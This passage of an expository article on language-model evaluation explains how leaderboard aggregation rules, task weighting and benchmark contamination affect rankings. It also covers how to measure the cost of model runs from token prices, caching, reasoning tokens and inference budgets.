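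In practice, adding a system to a rank-based leaderboard can change the order of the others. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied voting rules to GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the systems already there. This happened about eight times per run on average under Borda and never under the arithmetic mean. It happened about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it.

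The choice of rule also affected whether GLUE looked saturated. Researchers had been calling it saturated because many systems had overtaken the human baseline on average score. Counting only first places moved the human baseline up 13 places to second, because people were still the best at several tasks.

In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven systems on performance, efficiency and fairness. Efficiency had four measures for each task, so it had the most influence on an unweighted Borda count. DeBERTa ranked first on average performance but last in the Borda count.

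A model's rank can depend on how carefully the testers set up its competitors. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) recalculated the Borda ranking on MTEB, a leaderboard for models that convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one of the larger models its best prompt changed that model's rank much less than changing its competitors' prompts did.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings is free of such defects. His theorem is about voting, but it applies to leaderboards if the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. With three or more models, no rule for merging the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

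- It produces a coherent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two models, and not on where C comes.
- No single task always decides the result.

Borda and the mean win rate violate the third condition, as the example with C shows. Pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A does better on more tasks, satisfies the third condition but can violate the first. A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, which leaves no consistent ranking of the three.

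So any leaderboard built only from ranks would go wrong on some possible set of results, though the actual results may never be such a set. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores. Model A's average lead over model B is the same whatever model C scores. But averaging treats a point on one task as worth a fixed number of points on another, and the theorem does not help choose that number. The theorem does not cover standardised scores either, but a new model can still reorder the others by changing the spread of scores on a task.

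*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often problems arise with real results. It used results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. These came from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework, now in maintenance mode, that records efficiency and other measures alongside accuracy. The analysis treated each subject as a separate election in which the voters were metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length.

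When three models were compared on accuracy, speed and answer length in formal logic, they formed a cycle in which each model beat the next on two of the three metrics. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was faster and more accurate than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. A search through sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

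Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are single-peaked when the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. On questions about human ageing, for example, the order is GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. The model at one end ranks first on accuracy, the model at the other end ranks first on speed, and GPT-4-0613 ranks first on short output. GPT-4-0613 therefore beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

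Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each combining one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. This share was 99.0% for settings with only accuracy metrics, but the four accuracy metrics were versions of the same exact-match test, so their rankings could hardly differ. For settings that included an efficiency metric, the share was 33.1%.

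Majority voting often works even when rankings are not single-peaked. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of the results for individual subjects were single-peaked, but 81% gave a coherent majority ranking. Many of the sets contained three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to be single-peaked. Accuracy is hard to merge with speed and length, which is a good reason to keep cost on a separate axis and build the quality score from measures of quality alone.

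### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

When models are ranked by average score, the order of any two depends on the task weights but not on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive rankings are to the weights by mixing random labels into the tasks of seven benchmarks. Random labels shrink the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, so in an average they have the same effect as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt then used an algorithm to search for the amounts of noise that changed the overall ranking most.

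The worst noise tended to reverse more pairs of models on benchmarks with higher diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the tasks' rankings have nothing in common. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and 11% of the pairs reversed. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of the pairs reversed. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

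Noise this severe is like making one task's weight a hundred times another's, which few designers would do. But even when no task's effective weight was more than twice another's, 13% of the pairs in the Open LLM ranking could reverse, and at least one of the top 100 models could move about 45 places.

These are worst cases, because the algorithm searched for harmful weights. Some tradeoff between diversity and stability is also inevitable, since no weighting can change the order if all tasks agree on it. The choice of weights therefore matters less when a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, and most when an index deliberately covers unrelated skills.

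Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven leaderboards that use win rates. They first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added weaker ones. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model could move half the length of the ranking or more.

### Manipulating a composite

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the benchmark's own tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks this would take to bring a model to first place. They assumed that the model would get a perfect score on every task it trained on and that its other scores would stay the same. They took each model on two leaderboards in turn, 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. For the median model, the developer would have to train on this many tasks:

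| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is easy to manipulate because a large gain on a few tasks can make up for small losses on many. Suppose a leader scores 80 on each of ten tasks, and a challenger scores 76 on eight of them and 50 on the other two. If training on those two tasks raises the challenger's score on each to 100, its average rises from 70.8 to 80.8. It then has a higher average than the leader, which still scores higher on the other eight tasks.

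The advantage of win rates also holds near the top of the MMLU ranking, where cheating is most tempting. Three of the 22 models (14%), including the current leader, could rank first under the mean by training on at most five subjects. Only the current leader (5%) could do so under the mean win rate.

The assumptions may make cheating look easier than it is, since leaked test questions may raise scores only partway and make the model worse at other things. The counts are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how much cheating would be needed. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks to cheat on is NP-hard under Borda, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

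Win rates can be manipulated in a different way. In the example with three models, B's developer could win by entering C. HELM's designers originally chose win rates because its tests use different metrics, but they switched to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. According to Gordienko and colleagues, they switched because win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to small differences in score.

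Choosing the weights after seeing the results can change which model wins, without any further training. Rofin and colleagues found that ten of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, could each beat every rival on a weighted majority of tasks for some choice of weights. T5, for example, would win if two question-answering tasks each had half the weight. No weights would make RoBERTa win, so a buyer using this rule could exclude it before choosing weights.

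### Choosing and reporting the weights

The analyst should base the weights on the intended use and fix them before seeing the results. A company that expects 70% of its requests to be coding and 30% to be writing can start with those shares as weights, which gives A a score of 81 and B a score of 71.8. If a badly written contract would harm the company far more than a faulty script, it should give writing more weight than its share of requests.

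The analyst should also publish the unweighted score for each task in its original units. Readers with other needs can then apply their own weights.

The report should state the range of weights over which the ranking holds. For A and B, A leads whenever coding's weight is above 44.4%. The company that put coding at 70% could be wrong by 25 percentage points without changing its choice. A company that put it at 45% should treat the models as tied. With more than two tasks, the analyst can vary one weight at a time, keep the others in proportion and note where the leader changes. As a quick check, the analyst can also leave out each task in turn.

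Several recent benchmarks include such checks. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how 13 models use software tools in financial work, left out each of its nine metrics in turn, rebalanced groups of metrics and replaced the mean with the median. The top three models never changed, and using the median swapped only one pair in the middle of the table. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models at building interactive data dashboards. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose scores were already too close to separate.

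Changing the weights may reorder the lower-ranked models without affecting the top places. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and second in every programming language under every weighting the researchers tried, but some of the models below them changed places. The researchers tried only weightings that kept the components in their original order of importance, so a reader who disagrees with that order can't rely on the result.

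In contrast, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how models adapt their style to a prompt, found that the same four models ranked highest under every scoring rule, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first with the published weights, while Gemma-3-27B ranked first on one component alone. A frontier based on these scores should treat the three as equal in quality, and the cheapest would then dominate the other two.

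## Measuring what a model run costs

The cost axis of a Pareto frontier needs a unit. Most analysts use dollars, but some use tokens, time or parameter counts, and the choice can change which models are on the frontier.

### Dollars, tokens, time and parameters

Parameter count is the worst of these units for a buyer. In the Mistral chart described earlier, it hid a twofold difference in price between two models. Kapoor and colleagues presume that Mistral chose active parameters because its models look better on that measure than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They argue that comparing models on several dimensions would stop being useful if every developer picked the proxy that made its own model look good. Parameter count also doesn't show how many tokens a model produces, and a small model that produces ten times as many as a large one can easily cost more.

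Token counts are attractive for research because they stay the same when prices change, but the price of a token varies widely between models. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1, $10 from GPT-5 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues drew the frontiers for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in both tokens and dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one, CORE-Bench Hard. (They skipped the ninth benchmark because they estimated that running Opus 4.1 on it would cost about $20,000.) Opus 4.1 often needed few tokens for its accuracy, but its output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as GPT-5's and its input tokens 12 times as much.

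Even for researchers, the token frontier is only a rough guide to a model's efficiency, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

Time is harder to measure than money. Kapoor and colleagues left it out because they ran many tasks at once, and providers limit how fast a customer can send requests. The recorded times would have included delays that an ordinary user wouldn't experience. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) avoided this by timing only the first 20 problems of a test, which ran one after another. The median response took 7.8 seconds from GPT-5.6 Terra and 17.8 seconds from Claude Fable 5, but one response from Fable 5 took eight minutes. Someone building a live service would need to know about the slow responses as well as the median.

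### The cost formula

The formula on OpenAI's rate card, given earlier, has three kinds of token. A fuller version is

cost = (1 − d) × (n_input × r_input + n_cached × r_cached + n_write × r_write + n_output × r_output) / 1,000,000 + fees

As before, each n is a number of tokens and each r is a price per million tokens. n_output includes reasoning tokens. The new term n_write counts tokens that the provider stores in its cache. Anthropic and some others charge a separate rate for these. The discount d applies to requests sent in batches, and the fees cover tools such as web search. The cost of a run is the total cost of all its requests, including those that failed.

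Cached input matters most for agents, because the scaffold usually resends the whole history at every step. Suppose an agent using GPT-6 Astra takes 50 steps. Its first request has 2,000 input tokens, and each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The requests total 2.55 million input tokens, which would cost $25.50 at the full price of $10 per million. If the provider has cached all the input from earlier steps, 2.45 million of those tokens cost $1 per million, and the total input cost falls to $3.45. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, the output adds $1.25 in either case. A report that ignored caching would give the cost of the run as $26.75 instead of $4.70, overstating it nearly sixfold.

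Real agents show the same pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* studies eight models on SWE-bench Verified. Input tokens made up most of the cost. Two runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, and Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

The caching discount varies. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth that of other tokens. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, reports that caching saves 66% on average where it is available, but only about one in five of the offers they track includes it. By their count, output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average.

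Batch discounts can be large too. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a news item about an earlier round of price cuts, mentions a 50% batch discount. An evaluator who can wait for results can use batch processing, but a company that answers customers in a live chat cannot, and would pay twice as much. Some evaluators also receive free credits, as Kapoor and colleagues did from OpenAI to test its models. An analyst should therefore calculate the cost from token counts and the prices that the intended user will pay, and use the invoice only to check the counts.

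### Repricing a run from its token counts

Published token counts let readers recalculate a frontier after a price change without running any model again. Of the four invented models from the beginning, D cost $80 and solved 80% of the tasks. If its provider cut the price by 80%, as OpenAI did with o3, D would cost $16 and dominate both B and C.

Token counts also show how far prices would have to move to change a result. Suppose two scaffolds use the same model. Scaffold A reads 1 million tokens and writes 200,000, while scaffold B reads 3 million and writes 50,000. At $1 per million for input and $5 for output, A costs $2.00 and B costs $3.25. They cost the same when

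r_output / r_input = (3,000,000 − 1,000,000) / (200,000 − 50,000) ≈ 13.3

B would be cheaper than A only if output cost more than 13 times as much as input. The average ratio is 3.74, so A's cost advantage is fairly safe, which a dollar total alone would not have shown.

*Think or Remember* (2026) derives a general version of this break-even price and states its limits. Repricing is valid only for the recorded behaviour, so the analyst needs new runs if the model, the prompt format or the mix of tasks changes. Repricing works for totals and averages, but readers cannot reprice a result published only as a median of individual cost ratios, because that median is not the ratio of the average costs.

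### Falling and rising prices

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. In March 2023, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model exceeded that score at $0.12. A trend fitted through these models and the ones in between has the price falling 40-fold per year. Across six benchmarks and many score thresholds, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was not sure that they would last.

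These are prices per token. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that a comparison by token price would mislead. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the price of running a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market at the time. They had data from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

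to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. (The performance term is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.) The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. Prices fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on problems in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics contest (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified they had only 13 data points, and the interval was wide enough to include no fall at all.

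These rates are much lower than Epoch AI's median. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they counted the extra tokens that recent models use, started later and so missed the early years of the market, and had many more models per benchmark. The benchmark-level estimate is more relevant to someone who reads a frontier to find out what a job will cost. The rate also depends on the score. It was 31-fold per year for the highest group of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

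Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold per year. This can happen even while prices at a fixed score fall. If those prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a run constant, about half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond disappeared, so a large part of the apparent progress had come with higher spending.

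Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in list prices up to March 2026. Input prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. The flagship result is partly due to Du's definition. Du counts a model as a flagship if its input costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a model whose price fell below that would leave the group. Still, more recent prices fit the claim that prices at the top of the market are not steadily declining. OpenAI charged $1.75 for input and $14 for output on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and $10 and $50 on GPT-6 Astra in September.

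Price cuts on existing models, like the one on o3, seem to be unusual. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release, and their data included only one case. The price of reaching a given score falls mostly because developers release new, cheaper models. Updating the prices in an old comparison therefore keeps its points accurate, but the frontier still goes out of date unless someone tests the new models.

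### Open-weight models and their hosts

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so many companies (hosts) may sell access to it, and it has no single list price. When the developer offered no official service, Epoch AI used the median price across hosts. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price, to estimate the least a buyer could pay. Hosts may charge more for faster responses, and some serve compressed versions of the model, which may give worse answers. An analyst who takes the score from one host and the price from another may therefore plot a combination that nobody sells. The safest practice is to run the benchmark on the host whose price appears in the chart, and to name that host.

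The lowest price can even rise. Gundlach and colleagues saw this happen when cheap hosts stopped offering old models.

Open-weight models also tend to use more tokens than closed models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. The price-index makers estimate that open models are 81% cheaper per token. At that discount, an open model that used four times the tokens would cost 76% as much to run as the closed model, and one that used ten times the tokens would cost 90% more. The two sources cover different models, so these figures only illustrate how much extra tokens can reduce the price advantage. In practice, open-weight models are often still good value. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, they made up much of the frontier at low and medium cost, while closed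 models made up the most accurate end.

A company that hosts an open-weight model itself pays for server time instead of tokens. If a rented server costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens in that time, the cost is $2 per million tokens when the server is always busy. If the server is busy only a tenth of the time, the cost is $20 per million. A reported self-hosting cost should therefore include the share of time the server was busy.

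### The price reversal phenomenon

Even with fixed prices and a single host, a price list may put models in the wrong order of cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often this happens. In the version of March 2026, they ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, with 11,872 questions in all. The tasks included contest mathematics, programming, visual puzzles, factual questions and open-ended chat. They defined a model's listed price as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens, and compared it with the total cost of answering the questions:

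| Model | Listed price | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |

The model with the lower listed price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), which covered all 28 pairs of eight models on nine sets of tasks. The share ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and GPT-5.2 cost $35, although Flash's listed price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

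One of the contest problems shows how this works. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved an AIME problem about a lottery, by much the same method. GPT-5.2 produced 461 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 562 tokens, 1,023 in total. (The paper's text wrongly gives 562 as the number of reasoning tokens.) Flash produced 11,749 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 586, which makes 12,335. At their output prices of $14 and $3 per million, the costs were

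GPT-5.2: 1,023 × $14 / 1,000,000 = $0.0143

Gemini 3 Flash: 12,335 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0370

GPT-5.2's price per output token was 4.7 times Flash's, but Flash used 12 times as many tokens, so Flash's output cost 2.6 times as much. Flash would have been cheaper if it had used fewer than about 4,800 tokens.

To test whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals in general, Chen and colleagues recalculated every cost with reasoning tokens free. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, a drop of about 70%. They also report Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 28 pairs and R reversals,

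τ = 1 − 2R/28

so the rise in τ from 0.56 to 0.87 is the same result in another form. The remaining reversals must come from differences in the length of prompts and visible answers.

The 21.8% reversal rate depends heavily on which configurations the researchers chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model they ran without reasoning, and by their published costs, it is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without it, 30 of 189 comparisons reverse, or 16%. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons at length, cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro despite a lower list price. Another nine reversals are between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher input price and GPT-5.2 the higher output price, so which counts as cheaper depends on how one combines the two prices. Still, a reversal in about one comparison in six is a strong warning against choosing by list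 price.

The model with the lower listed price may still be a good purchase when a reversal occurs. Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from accuracy, so the extra tokens may have improved the answers.

In the May 2026 version, Chen and colleagues extended the study to twelve sets of tasks, including some for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32% of 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was now 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its actual cost was 38% higher. The researchers attributed the cost differences to separate factors using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Besides reasoning tokens, the main cause was the number of turns, meaning how many times an agent acts and reads the result. One model might take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. The new version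 also used a different selection of models, so the rise from 21.8% to 32% does not isolate the effect of adding agent tasks.

The cost ranking also changed with the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than GPT-5.2 on the AIME problems ($9.45 against $6.19) but less on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge ($41 against $69). Even when a benchmark reports actual costs, its ranking may not hold for a buyer whose work is different.

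The cost of answering the same question varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, with GPT-5 Mini. The standard deviation across runs of a problem was about 29% of the mean.

This makes the cost of a single request hard to predict. A prediction based on the five most similar past questions was only 23% more accurate than always guessing a model's average cost, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was nearly useless. The total cost of a benchmark varies much less. If 60 problems cost about the same on average and each varies independently by 29%, the total varies by only 29% / √60, or about 4%. One run therefore gives a decent estimate of a benchmark's cost, unless a few problems account for most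 of it.

### Accounting for every call

Moon's study goes further by recording what each paid call delivered. It is small but unusually careful. Moon registered the design, fixing the questions, marking rules and statistical analysis before seeing the results. The study used the 30 problems of AIME 2026, mainly to compare Claude Sonnet 5 with effort explicitly set to high against the same model with no effort setting. Each of these two setups received every problem five times. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5, also with no effort setting, received every problem once. All 360 calls took place on July 18, 2026, with a limit of 64,000 output tokens and no automatic retries.

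Moon calls the thing under test a contract. It is close to a configuration, but it also includes the model the provider actually served, the type of service and the prices at the time.

Every call went into exactly one of five categories:

- a correct answer
- a wrong answer
- no answer because the model reached the output limit
- no answer for another reason
- a failure by the provider, such as a timeout or a server error

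The total cost includes every call, even those that failed. The 150 calls to Sonnet 5 with no effort setting cost about $10.50 and produced 137 correct answers, which is 7.7 cents per correct answer but only 7.0 cents per call. Dropping failed calls can also distort the average cost per call in either direction. A failed call is expensive when the model reasons up to its limit and never answers, but some of Sonnet 5's wrong answers were very cheap. On one problem at high effort, its calls ranged from $0.0006 for a wrong answer to $0.39 for a correct one.

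Leaving out the effort setting has different effects on different models. Two days before the main session, Moon compared the providers' documentation with the responses to 19 test requests. The responses confirmed that the three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort. According to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 all default to high. But Fable 5 always reasons, Sonnet 5 turns reasoning on or off automatically, and Opus 4.8 doesn't reason unless the user turns reasoning on. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort setting.

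Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort, so its two versions should have run at the same effort level. Yet the calls with an explicit setting cost an average of 1.0 cent (15%) more, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents, and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. The explicit call always came first in the queue, so the gap might reflect the order or short-term conditions at the provider. Moon therefore treats it as a description of that day's session, not as an effect of the setting. A 15% gap between nominally identical settings is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting small cost differences.

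The gap is nearly invisible in the medians, because it comes mostly from expensive calls:

| Configuration | Median cost per call | Mean cost per call | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no setting | $0.018 | $0.023 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no setting | $0.041 | $0.070 | $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | $0.042 | $0.080 | $0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5, no setting | $0.105 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

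Fable 5's mean cost per call was about twice its median. Its 30 calls cost $6.47, nearly a third of which came from a single call, while 30 times the median is only $3.14. The mean is the right figure for a budget or a frontier, because multiplying it by the number of calls gives the total. The median is useful for estimating the cost of a typical call. With only 30 problems, one expensive call can shift the mean a lot, so Fable 5's mean is much less certain than Terra's. Moon's interval for Fable 5's mean runs from 11 to 37 cents.

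Moon also published the study's total cost, $33.04. The main session accounted for $29.71, which matched the providers' billing pages to the cent. Most of the rest went to pilot runs, with a few cents for the test requests and an interrupted call that was still billed. Where a failed request had no recorded price, Moon left the cost blank instead of entering zero, so readers can tell a missing figure from a free call. The results cover one kind of problem on one day, but the accounting method would work for any evaluation.

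### Costs outside the API bill

The provider's bill leaves out human labor, which for many jobs costs more than the model. Suppose a company uses one of two models to read 1,000 invoices. Model A costs $0.02 per invoice and gets 8% wrong, while model B costs $0.10 and gets 3% wrong. If correcting each mistake takes $3 worth of an employee's time, A costs $260 in total ($20 for the model and $240 for corrections) and B costs $190 ($100 and $90). B is 27% cheaper overall, even though its API bill is five times as high. This assumes that the mistakes are easy to find. If someone has to check every invoice at $1 each, both totals rise by $1,000 and B is only about 6% cheaper.

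Human help can also raise a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Most agent benchmarks test agents working alone, so they may underestimate what an agent can do with help, and they don't measure what that help would cost.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of setting up a system, such as searching for a good prompt, from the variable cost of each run. In their test on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, an automatic search for shorter prompts cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings paid for the search after about 1,350 tasks, so a company with only a few hundred questions would have lost money on it. With millions of questions, the fixed cost would be negligible.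 It is therefore best to report the two costs separately so that readers can divide the fixed cost by their own number of tasks.

Evaluators should also separate their own expenses from the cost of running the model. If a language model grades the answers, its tokens are a testing cost. They belong on the cost axis only if the finished product would use the same grader, for example to decide whether to retry.

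Finally, the cost of running an agent includes the computers it uses as well as its tokens. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran its agents on hundreds of virtual machines, and its tasks needed anything from a basic processor to a GPU. For agents that run scientific experiments, computing can be the largest expense. An agent that spends $5 on tokens and trains a model for ten hours on a GPU at $3 an hour costs $35 in total. If another agent spends $15 on tokens to plan more carefully and needs only two hours of training, it costs $21. A chart of API costs alone would show the first agent costing a third as much as the second.

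## Setting budgets and reasoning effort before comparing models

A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks at $1 per task may solve 70% of them at $10 per task. Each model is therefore a curve on a chart of cost and quality, and a single point shows its results at only one budget. A different budget can change which models are on the frontier.

### Score as a function of spending

Let s(x) be the score that a configuration reaches when it spends x on each task. The unit of x can be dollars, tokens or hours. METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), a note by Tom Cunningham, compares several ways of turning this curve into a single number. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.) Two invented models show how much the choice matters:

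| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 10% |
| $1 | 55% | 40% |
| $10 | 60% | 70% |
| $100 | 60% | 85% |

If both scores rise evenly between the rows on a logarithmic scale, the curves cross at about $4 per task.

Most benchmark results report scores at a fixed budget. If model A leads by 15 points at $1 and model B leads by 10 points at $10, either developer could publish a truthful chart that ranks its own model first. Comparing scores at a fixed budget works well if both models' scores level off at low spending, because the exact budget then hardly matters. Evaluators sometimes keep the budget low on purpose, since with more to spend all the models might solve nearly everything and get similar scores.

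Another option is to raise each model's budget until its score plateaus, meaning that more spending hardly raises it. A's plateau is 60%. B's score was still rising at $100, so its plateau is unknown and 85% is only a lower bound. A plateau score also omits the cost of reaching it, and a buyer who can pay only $1 per task won't get B's 85%.

Spending at fixed score is the least money needed for a model to reach a target score. For a target of 40%, A needs $0.10 and B needs $1, so A is ten times cheaper. For a target of 70%, B needs $10 and A can't reach it at any price. Gundlach and colleagues' study of falling prices, described earlier, used this kind of measure. This measure would capture progress fully if each new model reached every score for the same fraction of the old cost. But METR notes that new models also seem to reach scores that were nearly out of reach for earlier ones at any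 cost.

Returns to spending measure how fast the score rises. Many curves roughly follow

s(x) = a + b log₁₀ x

over some range, so that each tenfold increase in spending adds b points. For scores with no upper limit, such as how much faster an agent makes a program run, a power law may fit better:

s(x) = c × xᵉ

The exponent e is the elasticity, so if e is 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the score. Comparing models only by how much they gain from extra spending can mislead, because it leaves out how high they score. Between $0.10 and $1, B gains 30 points and A gains 15, yet A scores higher at both budgets.

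Charts of these curves usually have a logarithmic cost axis, which makes the returns look better than they are. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains, a straight line on such a chart means that equal gains cost exponentially more. Raising B from 40% to 70% costs an extra $9 per task, or $0.30 per point, while raising it from 70% to 85% costs another $90, or $6 per point.

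In practice, the curves for two methods can cross, so the better method depends on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested several ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, the model solved 80.0% of the tasks when the best of several independent solutions was kept, and 57.8% when it revised its work in a loop after feedback. With 5,000 tokens per task, it solved 77.8% with the first method and 93.3% with the loop.

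METR (2026) has also used a crossing as a measure. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. METR first applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Curves may cross less often when the scaffold is the same and only the model differs. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. But larger models usually cost more per token, so two curves that never cross when plotted against tokens can still cross when plotted against dollars.

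### Budgets far above the usual

The largest study of such curves is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each run had a token limit of 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark, which is 10 to 1,000 times typical defaults. When a conversation grew too long for the model, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

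One long run can show how a model's score changes with its token budget. For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The curve at t tokens is the average score the runs had reached by then. Suppose four of five runs solve a task, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The average score is then 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million.

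The main experiment included Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria), as well as FrontierMath. The table gives the average gain from the usual budget to the study's budget. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

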